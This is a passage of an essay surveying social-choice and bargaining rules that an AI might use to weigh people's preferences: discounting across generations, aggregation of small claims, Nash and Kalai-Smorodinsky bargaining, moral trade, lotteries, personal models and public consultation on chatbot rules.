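Counting later generations also changes how an AI can handle differences in patience. Jackson and Yariv proved that a planner with a single discount factor must either follow one person or sometimes override a unanimous preference, but they considered only one generation's preferences. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, require the planner to follow a preference only if every person in every present and future generation shares it. If everyone alive would ruin the environment to consume more, the usual Pareto principle requires the planner to agree, but Feng and Ke's version lets it refuse because later people would be worse off. With fewer unanimous preferences to respect, the planner can use one discount factor and still give some weight to everyone in every generation.

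That factor has to be high enough, and how high depends on two further assumptions: whether people differ only in their patience or also in what they want within a single period, and whether there is a last generation.

| What people want within a period | Last generation? | The planner must be more patient than |
|---|---|---|
| All want the same things | Yes | the least patient person |
| Utility functions are linearly independent | Yes | the most patient person |
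| Either of these | No | the most patient person |

Utility functions are linearly independent if none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. Feng and Ke call this the generic case, because even people with identical tastes would usually have linearly independent utility functions if their tastes changed slightly.

Suppose Ann has a discount factor of 0.99 and Bob has one of 0.9. Each lives for one period and has a successor with the same tastes and patience. If Ann and Bob want different things, and the AI gives each one's tastes half the weight, it must keep that balance in the next period. If the AI's discount factor is 0.995, each one's tastes need a weight of 0.5 × 0.995 = 0.4975 in that period. Ann's concern for the next period provides 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, which leaves 0.0025 for her successor. Bob's provides 0.45, which leaves 0.0475 for his. If the AI's factor is 0.95 instead,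 each one's tastes need only 0.475, which is less than the 0.495 from Ann. Her successor's weight would have to be −0.02, so the AI would count that person's wishes against them.

If Ann and Bob want the same things, only the combined weight has to be right. The AI can then use a factor of 0.95 by giving nearly all the weight to Bob's family and a tiny amount to Ann's. This works only if there is a last generation. Otherwise, however small Ann's weight is, her concern for the future shrinks so slowly that it eventually exceeds the combined weight that a factor of 0.95 allows.

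People who are impatient about the near future may be more patient about delays further off. If the time horizon is long enough, the planner's discount factor must exceed these people's long-run discount factor, the one they apply to an extra year's delay in the distant future. Feng and Ke think their result may justify a near-zero discount rate like the one in the Stern Review, the British report that called for strong and immediate action on climate change. This depends on the planner using the same discount factor every year. Millner and Heal reject that requirement, and an AI that let its yearly discount rate fall over time would not have to be so patient at the start.

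### Patient people and compound interest

Patient values could also gain influence without help from the designer, because patient people save more. Suppose they start with 1% of the world's wealth and reinvest a 5% return every year, while everyone else spends their return. They would own half of all wealth after about 94 years. If their wealth instead grows by 3% a year and everyone else's by 2%, reaching half would take about 470 years.

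Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this could favour altruists, who have a reason to save because they can help more people later, and who may also choose to have more children. Full automation might strengthen the effect. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) explains that saving has so far tended to reduce its own returns, because hammers are worth less when there aren't enough workers to use them. If machines could do all the work, extra capital could be put to use without extra workers. In Patel's summary, the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors would control all the galaxies. A later essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, objects that buyers want some goods to involve people. For example, a concert would still need human performers even if robots could play the music just as well, so the owners of capital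 may not receive nearly all the income.

People may make the most important decisions early, with lasting results, before the savings of the patient have grown enough to matter. In the slower of the two examples above, the patient would own less than 3% of the world's wealth after a century. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that patient people can have bad values. They may want the galaxies for themselves or serve a harmful ideology, and it may even be right to discount the future. Trammell and Patel regard the eventual dominance of the patient as a problem of extreme inequality, for which they see no obvious solution.

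Saving gives people influence over an AI only if the weight it gives their preferences depends on their wealth, as Negishi weights do, or on their bargaining power. An AI that weighted everyone equally would give savers no extra influence, though they would still own a great deal in the world it made decisions about.

### Adding up many small claims

If future people have standing, they could outweigh everyone alive today because there may be so many of them. Philosophers who prioritise the far future estimate that the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. A policy that improved each one's chance of survival by one in a trillion would save 100 lives on average, so an AI that maximised the sum would let dozens of people die today to carry it out.

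Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that this conflicts with a widespread doubt about adding up small claims. In one example, a bystander can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but only by making all the passengers late. It seems wrong to let him die, however many passengers there are. None of them faces anything comparable to death, and no one experiences the sum of all the delays.

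In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that halves a country's one-in-a-million risk of a fatal catastrophe. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation. But each citizen's chance of survival rises by only five in ten million. To judge whether such a small claim can compete with a patient's, Curran asks whether someone could refuse to run a comparable risk to save a life. If Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road, he ought to cross, even at a tiny risk of being killed. The citizens' claims are therefore too weak to compete with the patients'.

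Looking at how many people will die, rather than at each citizen's chances, does not justify Arthur in choosing the research. It would if the citizens' risks were independent, because the research would then almost certainly save about 50 people, and Arthur could tell the patients so. But a catastrophe of this kind kills everyone or no one, so there is a 99.99995% chance that the research makes no difference to whether anyone dies. Arthur would be letting ten people die for research that would almost certainly save nobody.

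Curran does not conclude that people should ignore the far future. A moral theory that forbids work on catastrophic risks also seems wrong, so the conflict may count against the doubts about adding up claims. Perhaps no theory can fit both judgments. The argument doesn't apply to actions that are very likely to affect the future, such as leaving money in trust, and it may be weaker if future people would otherwise be very badly off.

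The first of these exceptions could cover much of what a powerful AI does. Future people's claims on Arthur are weak because he has little control over what happens to them. An AI that could decide how humanity uses its resources for centuries would have much more control. If it used up something that later people needed, it would do each of them a large and foreseeable harm, so each person's claim would be strong on its own. Refusing to add up small claims would also protect the hated person in Dai's example from a million onlookers who each want a little satisfaction. A designer who adopts this rule for that reason has to accept that it gives little weight to remote chances of helping future people, however many of them there are.

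## Bargaining and trade instead of summing

An AI that maximises a sum can take everything from one person if others gain enough. In bargaining, each party can refuse, so a deal has to leave everyone at least as well off as no deal would. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement from those available, given the disagreement point.

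### Two ways to pick a deal

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, sets each person's utility at the disagreement point to zero and picks the agreement with the largest product of gains. In the linear version of the example with a hundred people, suppose nobody gets anything if talks fail. Each A-supporter then gains *s* and each B-supporter gains 1 − *s*, so the AI maximises

*s*^80 × (1 − *s*)^20.

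The logarithm of this is 80 ln *s* + 20 ln(1 − *s*), the same weighted sum as in the diminishing version. Maximising it gives farming 80% of the land and wilderness 20%, whereas maximising a weighted sum of the same linear utilities gave wilderness nothing.

Maximizing the product also means that the choice doesn't depend on the units used for each person's utility. If the AI measured one person's utility on a scale ten times as large, every product would be ten times as large and the AI would choose the same agreement. The drawback is that the AI no longer compares how strongly different people feel. If the twenty regard the land as sacred and the eighty only want slightly cheaper food, the Nash solution still keeps only 20% of the land as wilderness, whereas a sum on a common scale would protect all the land.

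*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different solution from different axioms. The AI finds the largest gain each person could get from any deal that nobody would refuse. It then gives everyone the same fraction of their largest gain, and makes that fraction as high as possible. In the land example, everyone's largest gain is 1, so *s* must equal 1 − *s*, and each use gets half the land.

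If only one person in the hundred wanted wilderness, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would still give it half the land, while the Nash solution would give it 1%. But the Nash split depends on how many people are on each side only because each of the hundred bargains separately. If each side sent a single negotiator, the AI would maximise *s*(1 − *s*) and split the land equally. A designer who uses the Nash solution therefore still has to decide who the parties are, and a group could gain by passing itself off as many parties.

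### The axioms that separate them

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both Pareto-efficient, treat parties in identical positions identically, and don't depend on the units of anyone's utility. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* calls solutions with roughly these three properties "standard". Among standard solutions, only Nash satisfies independence and only Kalai-Smorodinsky satisfies monotonicity.

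Independence means that removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their agreement. Nash's proof for two people depends on it. He rescales their utilities so that the agreement with the largest product gives each of them 1. No other agreement can then give them more than 2 in total, because if one did, some lottery between it and the first agreement would have a larger product. He then adds imaginary options to make the set symmetrical, none of which gives them more than 2 in total. By symmetry and efficiency, the two choose the point where each gets 1. By independence, they still choose it when the imaginary options are removed.

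Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a cake and each has linear utility. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give them half each. If a new rule stops Bob from having more than half, the Nash solution doesn't change. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, Bob's largest possible gain is now half the cake while Ann's is still all of it, so Ann gets two thirds and Bob one third. Bob's share falls because he lost options he was never going to get, which may seem odd. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, reports that Luce and Raiffa criticised the independence axiom in 1957 for ignoring cases like this. Removing options can favour one party, who then seems entitled to a better deal. Nash himself had expressed misgivings about the axiom.

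Monotonicity means that if new options let Bob get at least as much as before, whatever Ann gets, he should not end up worse off. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose Ann and Bob can have 0.75 each, or one can have 1 and the other nothing, or they can hold a lottery between these. The Nash solution is 0.75 each, where the product of their utilities is 0.56. Now add an option that gives Ann 1 and Bob 0.7. Bob can get at least as much as before at any given level of Ann's utility, but the new option has a product of 0.7, so the Nash solution switches to it and Bob loses 0.05. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 0.77 each, by a lottery between the new option and Bob's favourite.

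Fairness does not obviously require either axiom. Nash wanted to work out what two rational people with equal bargaining skill "should expect to get", so a designer who uses his solution to decide what people deserve needs a further argument.

### What happens if talks fail

The disagreement point can matter as much as the choice of solution. The table shows how much land goes to wilderness in the linear example.

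| If talks fail | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything | 20% | 50% |
| Farming takes 60%, wilderness keeps 10%, fighting ruins the rest | 16% | 25% |
| The AI does what one randomly chosen person wants | 20% | 20% |

In the second row, the parties keep what they could have had without a deal and divide only the 30% that would otherwise be lost. In the last row, they have nothing to bargain over, because each A-supporter already expects 0.8 and each B-supporter 0.2, and no deal could make both groups better off.

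In the 2021 discussion with Wei Dai, Vanessa Kosoy proposed bargaining among everyone alive, with "everyone dies" as the disagreement point. She reasoned that if people fail to build an AI that serves them, somebody will build one with alien goals that kills them all. Under such a bargain, no one would get an outcome they considered worse than death. She also mentioned the randomly chosen person as an alternative with its own advantages and disadvantages.

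Death is a low minimum, and it makes the Nash solution behave more like a sum. Suppose being alive is worth 1 to each of the hundred, in addition to what they get from the land. An A-supporter's gain over death is then 1 + *s* and a B-supporter's is 2 − *s*, and the product is largest when farming gets all the land. This is because the Nash solution depends on percentage changes in gains. When staying alive is a large part of everyone's gain, losing the wilderness takes away only a modest percentage of a B-supporter's, so the eighty outweigh the twenty. In this example, wilderness gets some land only if being alive is worth less than a third as much as the land. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still divides the land equally.

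Kosoy saw a related problem for people whom millions hate. Suppose a man and a million others each gain 1 from being alive, and each of the million would gain another 0.00001 if the man lost everything that makes his life better than death. Under the Nash solution, he loses about 90% of his gain. He never loses all of it, because the product of everyone's gains would then be zero, but he could be left with a life barely better than death. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, he keeps 99.999% of his gain, because those who hate him already have nearly everything they could get. Kosoy preferred it for this reason and described it as essentially maximising a minimum over all users.

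She added that very unequal maximum gains might upset this. Suppose ten people each want all the land and ninety each want a small garden. The ten can average only a tenth of what they want, so strictly equal fractions would limit the ninety to a tenth of the happiness a garden would bring them, even if gardens took up almost no space. Theorists can repair the rule by raising the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on, which would give the ninety their gardens.

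If everyone on Earth has a veto, one person with unusual views can also prevent any deal. Someone who sincerely thinks that human extinction would be better than any future with suffering in it gains nothing from a deal that keeps people alive. Kosoy therefore expected to need a way to filter out outliers, though her denosing operator would reduce the need. Another participant thought it nearly certain that such people exist and asked what rule would identify them. If one person would rather die than live in a world with a certain religion, and another would rather die than live in a world without it, removing either of them makes a deal possible. The participant also expected unusual moral views to be more common among intelligent and creative people, so a filter might remove some of those who had thought hardest about ethics.

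### AI lawyers

A bargaining solution needs people's utility functions, which they have reasons to misreport. If Ann persuades the AI that she would rather have no deal than less than 60% of the cake, the Nash solution gives her that 60% and half of what is left, for a total of 80%. If Bob makes the same claim, their demands add up to more than the whole cake and there is no deal.

Kosoy suggested giving each person an "AI lawyer" that would make the best possible case for them. People would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and good negotiators would have no advantage over bad ones. She acknowledged that this would not produce the ideal bargaining solution, because the lawyers would still be playing against each other.

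Dai objected that each lawyer has the same incentive to lie as its client. A lawyer gains by claiming that some acceptable outcomes are worse than death, since this removes them from the possible deals. Each lawyer would push such claims until the chance of a better deal no longer outweighed the added risk of no deal. The lawyers would therefore accept some probability that everyone dies, much as countries in an AI race accept risks that fall mostly on others. If they knew that the real result of failure was milder than death, they would lie more, and talks would fail more often.

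Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution. She listed other possibilities, such as reliable lie detectors, or learning people's preferences from records made before anyone had a reason to lie. But a lie detector might miss self-deception, and old records might not contain enough information. Rules can sometimes be designed to give people a reason to be honest, but most of these rely on payments, and there are many proofs that no such rule exists without money.

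This is a serious weakness, but people can also gain by exaggerating under a weighted sum, as the majority did in the Moral Machine model. Exaggeration distorts the result in both cases, but in bargaining it can also cause the deal to fail.

### Trading across moral disagreements

Kosoy noted that bargaining would also produce exchanges. If Alice's private utopia contains something that she hardly cares about but Bob finds very objectionable, and the reverse is true of Bob's, the deal removes both. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives this kind of exchange its name and defines it as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

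In one of Ord's examples, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Neither has changed their mind, but each thinks the deal makes the world better. Opponents on a single issue can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the gifts would cancel out, both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The trade can still work if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each then values the two gifts together as much as $500 for their own side. The deal is worthwhile to them if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

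People who value the present and people who value the future can trade in the same way. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to use early and 100 to use late. A present-minded group owns 80 of each and values a late unit at 0.3 of an early one. A future-minded group owns the other 20 of each and values early and late units equally. The future-minded group trades its 20 early units for 40 of the other group's late ones.

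| Group | Before: early, late | Value to the group | After: early, late | Value to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-minded | 80, 80 | 104 | 100, 40 | 112 |
| Future-minded | 20, 20 | 40 | 0, 60 | 60 |

The present-minded group would give as many as 3.3 late units for one early unit, and the future-minded group would accept anything over one, so both gain if they trade two late units for each early one. If each group bargains as a single party and keeps its own units when talks fail, the future-minded group trades its 20 early units for about 43 late ones under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

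An AI that maximised a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 on the present-minded group and 0.2 on the future-minded group, would give the future-minded group nothing. An early unit adds 0.8 to the sum if the present-minded group gets it and 0.2 if the future-minded group does. A late unit adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 if the present-minded group gets it and 0.2 if the future-minded group does. The present-minded group therefore gets all 200 units, for a score of 104, compared with 101.6 for the trade. If the future-minded group's weight rose from 20% to 24%, it would go from getting nothing to getting all the late units.

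### Whether people would trade

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't eating meat in secret. The two can check up on each other, or each put money in escrow and lose it if they break the deal. She also has to trust that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Contracts don't help with that, and it is much harder to check because Paul himself may not know.

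Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election on deals in which people who planned to give to opposing sides would redirect their money to a neutral cause. Large majorities were open to trades between Democrats and Republicans, and smaller majorities to trades over abortion. People with stronger views were less willing, as Pelc's model predicted. The model also predicted that people would be keener to trade with a more committed opponent, whose concessions would benefit them more, but they were not. Respondents' main practical worry was whether they could trust the other side, followed by discomfort at treating beliefs as something to sell. When Pelc tried to make the idea seem normal by mentioning that legislators trade votes, people became less open to it.

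Agreeing to a deal in a survey is easier than keeping one, but the results suggest that most people don't rule out moral trade. Pelc also points out that moral trade depends on people having different priorities. Victoria and Paul can trade because he doesn't much mind what he eats. As politics becomes more polarised, more issues become matters of party loyalty, and opponents have fewer things they don't mind trading away.

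Trades between richer and poorer countries already exist. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, in return for protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Bolivia may also have valued the forest, but the two sides differed in how much they would give up for it.

### How far trade could satisfy everyone

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in an essay for Forethought that trade is the most likely way to reach a future close to the best possible. Suppose most people have common-sense values and would be happy with a flourishing Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. A weighted sum could reach the same result, but only if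 its weights and utilities reflected how little the majority cares about distant galaxies.

People may also have reason to trade because they differ in patience, attitude to risk, or attachment to particular places. Two groups may even find one use of resources that suits both. If one wants beings to be blissful and the other wants them to be wise, they could create beings that are both. Suppose that devoting all the resources to such beings would give each group 90% of what it could achieve by using all the resources its own way. A group that owns 80% of the resources and a group that owns the other 20% would then both gain by pooling them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could help by finding such deals and enforcing contracts that nobody can break.

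In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse suggests there may be room for compromise between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who hope for successors quite unlike us. In general, he sees reason for optimism when each side wants things that the other side would give up little, by its own standards, to grant.

Trade achieves much less when both sides have linear values and don't discount the future. If one group wants every galaxy filled with one kind of mind and the other wants every galaxy filled with another, a galaxy is worth the same to both and neither gains from a swap. The owners of 20% of the galaxies get 20% of what they want. This is still better than a weighted sum, which would give them nothing, but their share comes from what they owned at the start. Similar views can leave even less room for trade. Two people who think worship matters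 most but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Linear values may also become more common, because very rich people run out of things they want only a little of. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the timing of a deal therefore matters. If Nash bargaining took place now, many people might get most of what they want from goods that quickly lose their appeal. Once they are rich enough to have those goods anyway, they have only the wants that more resources never satisfy left to bargain over.

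Dai doubted that Kosoy's scheme would offer much to people with such values. It would guarantee everyone a pleasant life, which Dai guessed was about halfway between extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. If the best future were worth 10^20 and extinction 1, halfway would be 10^10, or one ten-billionth of the best. Kosoy replied that hardly anyone is really a utilitarian. She wanted a deal that nearly everyone would find much better than extinction, and good enough that nobody would start a war for a better one. This is a reasonable aim for a peace treaty, but Dai was unsure whether something close to utilitarianism is right, and a permanent deal could not be corrected later. The split between the Milky Way and the other galaxies would address much of Dai's worry if the majority doesn't mind what happens far away.

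### Threats

Nash's 1950 model assumes that neither party can affect the other without the other's consent. That is plausible for two people bartering a book for a pen, but people with moral views care about what others do with their own property. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he pays her.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to cases with threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and these commitments set the disagreement point. In the earlier example of groups with early and late units, with each group bargaining as one party and no threats, the Nash solution is worth about 111 to the present-minded group and 63 to the future-minded group. Suppose the present-minded group can commit, if talks fail, to doing something the other group finds abhorrent. Carrying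 out this threat would leave the present-minded group 4 worse off and the future-minded group 80 worse off. The disagreement point moves from 104 and 40 to 100 and −40, and the Nash solution becomes 121 and 30. The future-minded group now gets less than the 40 it would have had if the two groups had left each other alone, although nobody carried out the threat.

If people carry out threats, the damage may be enormous. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which 1% of resources go into making things as bad as possible. If bad things count as much as good ones, the value of the future falls from 100 to 99 − 1 = 98. If they count a hundred times as much, it falls to 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they own to people who are more willing.

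One remedy is to ban threats and allow trade, but the two may be very hard to tell apart objectively. Moorhouse and MacAskill see a sign of this in existing laws, which ban blackmail and threats of violence but not every threat to do something that someone else finds terrible. Ord's worry about bad incentives shows why the line is hard to draw. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He has threatened nobody, and from outside his offer looks just like Paul's. Ord expects people to stop making such deals if they come to believe the deals do more harm than good. That should limit the damage in small cases like this one. But a technology that makes promises unbreakable could also make threats unbreakable, and Ord's expectation is less reassuring if the other side has superintelligent help and can bind itself in this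 way.

### Holdings in place of weights

The future-minded group did much better from trade than from the weighted sum, but only because it started with 20 units of each kind. If it had started with 5 of each, trading at the same price would have left it with 15 late units instead of 60, and with no units it would have got nothing. Trade therefore doesn't remove unequal weights. Critch and Russell's theorem implies that the result of the trade also maximises some weighted sum. The weights are about 77% for the present-minded group and 23% for the other, and at these weights the sum is the same whichever group gets the late units. Who gets them depends on the groups' holdings and the price they agree on.

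Holdings still protect a minority in a way that weights do not. A group that can refuse to trade keeps at least what it started with, as long as nobody can threaten it, while a group with a small weight can lose everything. Trade also helps people who care about others. If most people are indifferent to the welfare of conscious AI systems and could improve it cheaply, a minority who cares could pay them to do so. Under majority rule, the majority may ban what it doesn't value. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit although a minority values them highly and they are arguably not very harmful.

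How good this protection is depends on how people acquired their holdings. If a few people own nearly everything when the bargaining starts, the holders of most moral views will have little or nothing to trade. Two parties can also make a deal that harms a third. Ord thinks such harm is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, but animals and future generations can't take part.

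Bargaining can also reward people for a wrong they are already committing. In 1800, abolitionists could have offered to buy enslaved people to free them. Both sides might have considered that an improvement, and it would have been much better for the people freed. But the deal treats the slaveholder as entitled to sell his claim, and expecting such offers would have given him a reason to enslave more people. The enslaved had nothing to offer in return, because the law gave even their labour to someone else. An AI that began with the holdings of 1800 would have had to accept those claims or decide, before any bargaining, that they were invalid.

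## Shares, lotteries, personal models and public deliberation

Bargaining protects only people who have something to bargain with. A designer who wants to protect everyone else can build a guarantee into the rule the AI follows.

### Rules for one shared system

The table shows what several rules do in the linear version of the land example, where eighty people want farming and twenty want wilderness.

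| Rule | What wilderness gets | Can people gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | Nothing | Yes |
| Best outcome for the worst-off person | 50% of the land | Yes, and one person can be enough |
| Sum, with a minimum utility of 0.2 for everyone | 20% of the land | Yes |
| Median request | Nothing | No |
| Median request, with fixed votes added | 20% of the land | No |
| One person chosen at random decides | A 20% chance of all the land | No |
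| Maximal lottery | Nothing | Sometimes |

The worst-off rule gives half the land to wilderness even if only one person in the hundred wants it. If she lies and claims to gain half as much from wilderness as she does, the AI has to give wilderness two thirds of the land to bring her up to everyone else's level. An honest person who is hard to please gets the same result, so the AI may give much of the land to someone who gains little from it.

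A designer can also choose something between the average and the worst-off rule. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe ways to train AI models on a family of rules that maximise

(Σ wᵢuᵢ^*p*)^(1/*p*),

where wᵢ is person *i*'s weight and uᵢ is that person's utility. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary weighted average. As *p* falls, people with low utilities count for more. Wilderness gets 6% of the land when *p* is ½, about 20% when *p* is close to 0, and 33% when *p* is −1. A plain sum gave the same shares when people's own gains diminished, but here the designer decides how much inequality matters. Since any choice of *p* is hard to defend, Shapira and colleagues also propose training a small set of models that between them do nearly as well as possible under every rule in the family. People could then compare the models themselves.

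A guaranteed minimum keeps the sum as the objective but rules out any outcome that leaves someone below a floor. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues prove that the chosen outcome also maximises a weighted sum, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the land example, a floor of 0.2 raises each B-supporter's weight from 1 to 4. At that weight, every division of the land scores the same, so a designer needs the floor itself, not just the weights, to guarantee the 20% share.

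Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Under such a rule, other people's reports determine a menu of outcomes, and each person gets their favourite from the menu. Suppose everyone names the share of land they want farmed and the AI picks the middle request. The others' requests fix a range, and a person who asks for more than the top of that range gets the top. The plain median gives the majority everything, but the designer can correct this by adding 101 fixed votes that belong to nobody, one at each whole percentage from 0% to 100%. The middle of all 201 votes is then 80%.

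If the eighty want 60% of the land farmed, they get 60%, and if they want 90%, they get 80%. Averaging people's requests produced the same results once everyone exaggerated, but under this rule nobody has a reason to exaggerate. The rule is attractive for dividing one resource between two uses, but it can fail when there are more. If three people each want all the land for a different purpose, the median request for every purpose is zero.

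Letting one randomly chosen person decide is called random dictatorship. In the linear example, it gives everyone the same expected utility as a proportional split. With logarithmic utilities, everyone would much prefer the split, because the draw might leave them with nothing. Over thousands of small decisions, the draws even out and each group gets close to its share, but a single draw for all the world's land can't even out. If one person in a hundred wanted to poison the land, there would be a 1% chance that the AI would do so.

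A maximal lottery uses chance only when no option beats all the others. It sets the odds so that no single option would beat the lottery on average, counting the size of each majority. Farming wins every comparison by 80 to 20, so it gets all the land, which shows that a maximal lottery does not guarantee a minority its share. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beat B by one vote, B beat C by three and C beat A by seven. Each option's chance is then proportional to the majority between the other two, which gives A 27%, B 64% and C 9%. Voters submit only rankings, so they cannot exaggerate how much they care, but they can lie about the order. If one of the nine voters who prefer B to C to A falsely puts C first, B's chance rises to 78%. Gölz and colleagues found that a lottery of this kind loses the least utility in the worst case.

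### The cost of a lottery or a floor

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested some of these rules on real preferences. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices about who should get a donated kidney, where a charity should send surplus food, which chatbot answer is better and whom a driverless car should spare. The table shows how much utility people would lose if a random person decided, compared with maximising the sum. A loss of 100% would mean doing no better than tossing a coin between the two options.

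| Decision | Utility lost | Average majority margin (0 = even split, 1 = unanimity) |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Surplus food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Driverless cars | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The lottery loses the least value when people mostly agree, but minorities also need it least then. It can lose much more when a minority cares far more than the majority. If twenty people regard the land as sacred and eighty would merely enjoy cheaper food, as in the earlier example, wilderness is worth 20 in total and farming is worth 8. Random dictatorship averages 10.4, less than the 14 from a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit, though they did not find this pattern in their data.

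They also tried floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had judged chatbot answers. Under the plain sum, ordinary reward training and random dictatorship, some people did worse than they would have from a coin toss. A floor prevented this but lowered the average, because the AI could satisfy a small number of people only by making others considerably worse off. A floor is meant to protect people with unusual preferences, so the lower average doesn't mean the rule has failed. A designer who thought the drop too large could limit how much including any one person harms everyone else, but this would give those same people relatively less weight.

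Under the study's assumptions, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons predicts the same split of choices as picking an annotator at random for each question. A chatbot that chose answers with those probabilities would give minority answers their proportional share. Developers usually train chatbots to favour high-scoring answers much more strongly than this, so the shares are no longer proportional.

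### Personal models

Even a fair lottery would serve chatbot users badly. If a chatbot answered the question about life after death as a randomly chosen annotator would, someone hoping for the religious answer would get the secular one 52% of the time. Learning which answer each user wants would be better.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. For each user, a developer could instead keep a profile, train a few extra parameters, or give the chatbot that person's past conversations. Gârbacea reports that personalised models do 15–30% better than non-personalised ones on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation.

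Gârbacea calls personal models a Pareto improvement, because people with unusual preferences gain and nobody else loses. That is convincing when the preference is about the length or tone of an answer that only the user will read, but less so when a landlord who likes blunt letters sends one to a tenant. Personal models may also confirm what their users already believe, or learn to manipulate them. Gârbacea would therefore keep some safety rules the same for everyone, and people with different values would still have to agree on them.

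Learning what one person wants also takes a lot of data. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their personal models on choices held back from training. With about 480 comparisons per person, the models correctly predicted 88% of choices about kidneys. With about 57 per person, they correctly predicted 75% of choices about chatbot answers, and with about 69, only 60% of choices about driverless cars, where guessing would be right half the time. A developer can fill gaps with data from similar users, but this works worst for people who resemble few others.

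Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that predicting one user's preferences well does not show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. Matching the population's overall split doesn't show this either. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size favour a policy. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50% right. One of their examples is whether a city should have more car-free streets. Each resident's personal model could argue for that resident's view, but the city would still have to decide whether to allow cars on each street.

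### A private utopia for everyone

Giving people separate places to live would remove some of these conflicts. Kosoy suggested private utopias, each as isolated from the others as its owner wished. People who wanted the same kind of world could share one. She offered this as the minimum a good bargain should achieve, and thought it would be close to ideal for most people because they care little about what happens far away.

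In the land example, dividing the land into a hundred equal plots would produce 80% farming and 20% wilderness without anyone comparing utilities. But someone has to decide that the plots should be equal, and giving everyone an equal claim on resources is itself a way of weighting people. Plots also work less well when people care about how the whole resource is used, as all hundred do here, or when the use of one plot affects others through rivers or smoke.

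People may also want things that other people have to supply. Kosoy's own utopia would be full of interesting events, some of them bad, but without true death or eternal torture. She would have high status and play an unusually important part in it. Not everyone can have high status, so the AI would have to create people to fill the lower positions. Wei Dai pointed out that competition for status takes up a large part of many people's lives, so it is hard to imagine isolated utopias without these created people.

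An owner with crueller tastes than Kosoy's could create people and mistreat them. The proposed ban on copying living people without their consent would not protect these new people. A shared rule against cruelty would, but then owners would not fully control their own worlds, and the AI would have to determine which created beings have standing. A private world without cruelty would also do little to satisfy someone who, like the abolitionists, objects to cruelty wherever it happens.

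A utilitarian might consider most of these utopias a waste of resources, as Dai's earlier objection to Kosoy's scheme suggests, and the owners could say the same of the utilitarian's share. Another participant hoped that owners would improve their utopias over time with the AI's advice, but this depends on whether they want advice that might change their minds.

### Asking the public

Someone has to write the shared safety rules, and AI companies have begun to consult the public about them. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained a chatbot on principles from a consultation of about 1,000 Americans instead of its own list. After OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec in 2025, researchers and AI models turned participants' disagreements with the rules into proposed changes.

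The consultation looked mainly for preferences that many participants shared, so a view that only a few held had little chance of becoming a proposal. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. The more authority a rule had, the less likely the company was to change it in response to the public. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. Participants judged individual answers and did not have to weigh one principle against another. OpenAI also acknowledges that automating so much of the process might make it less legitimate.

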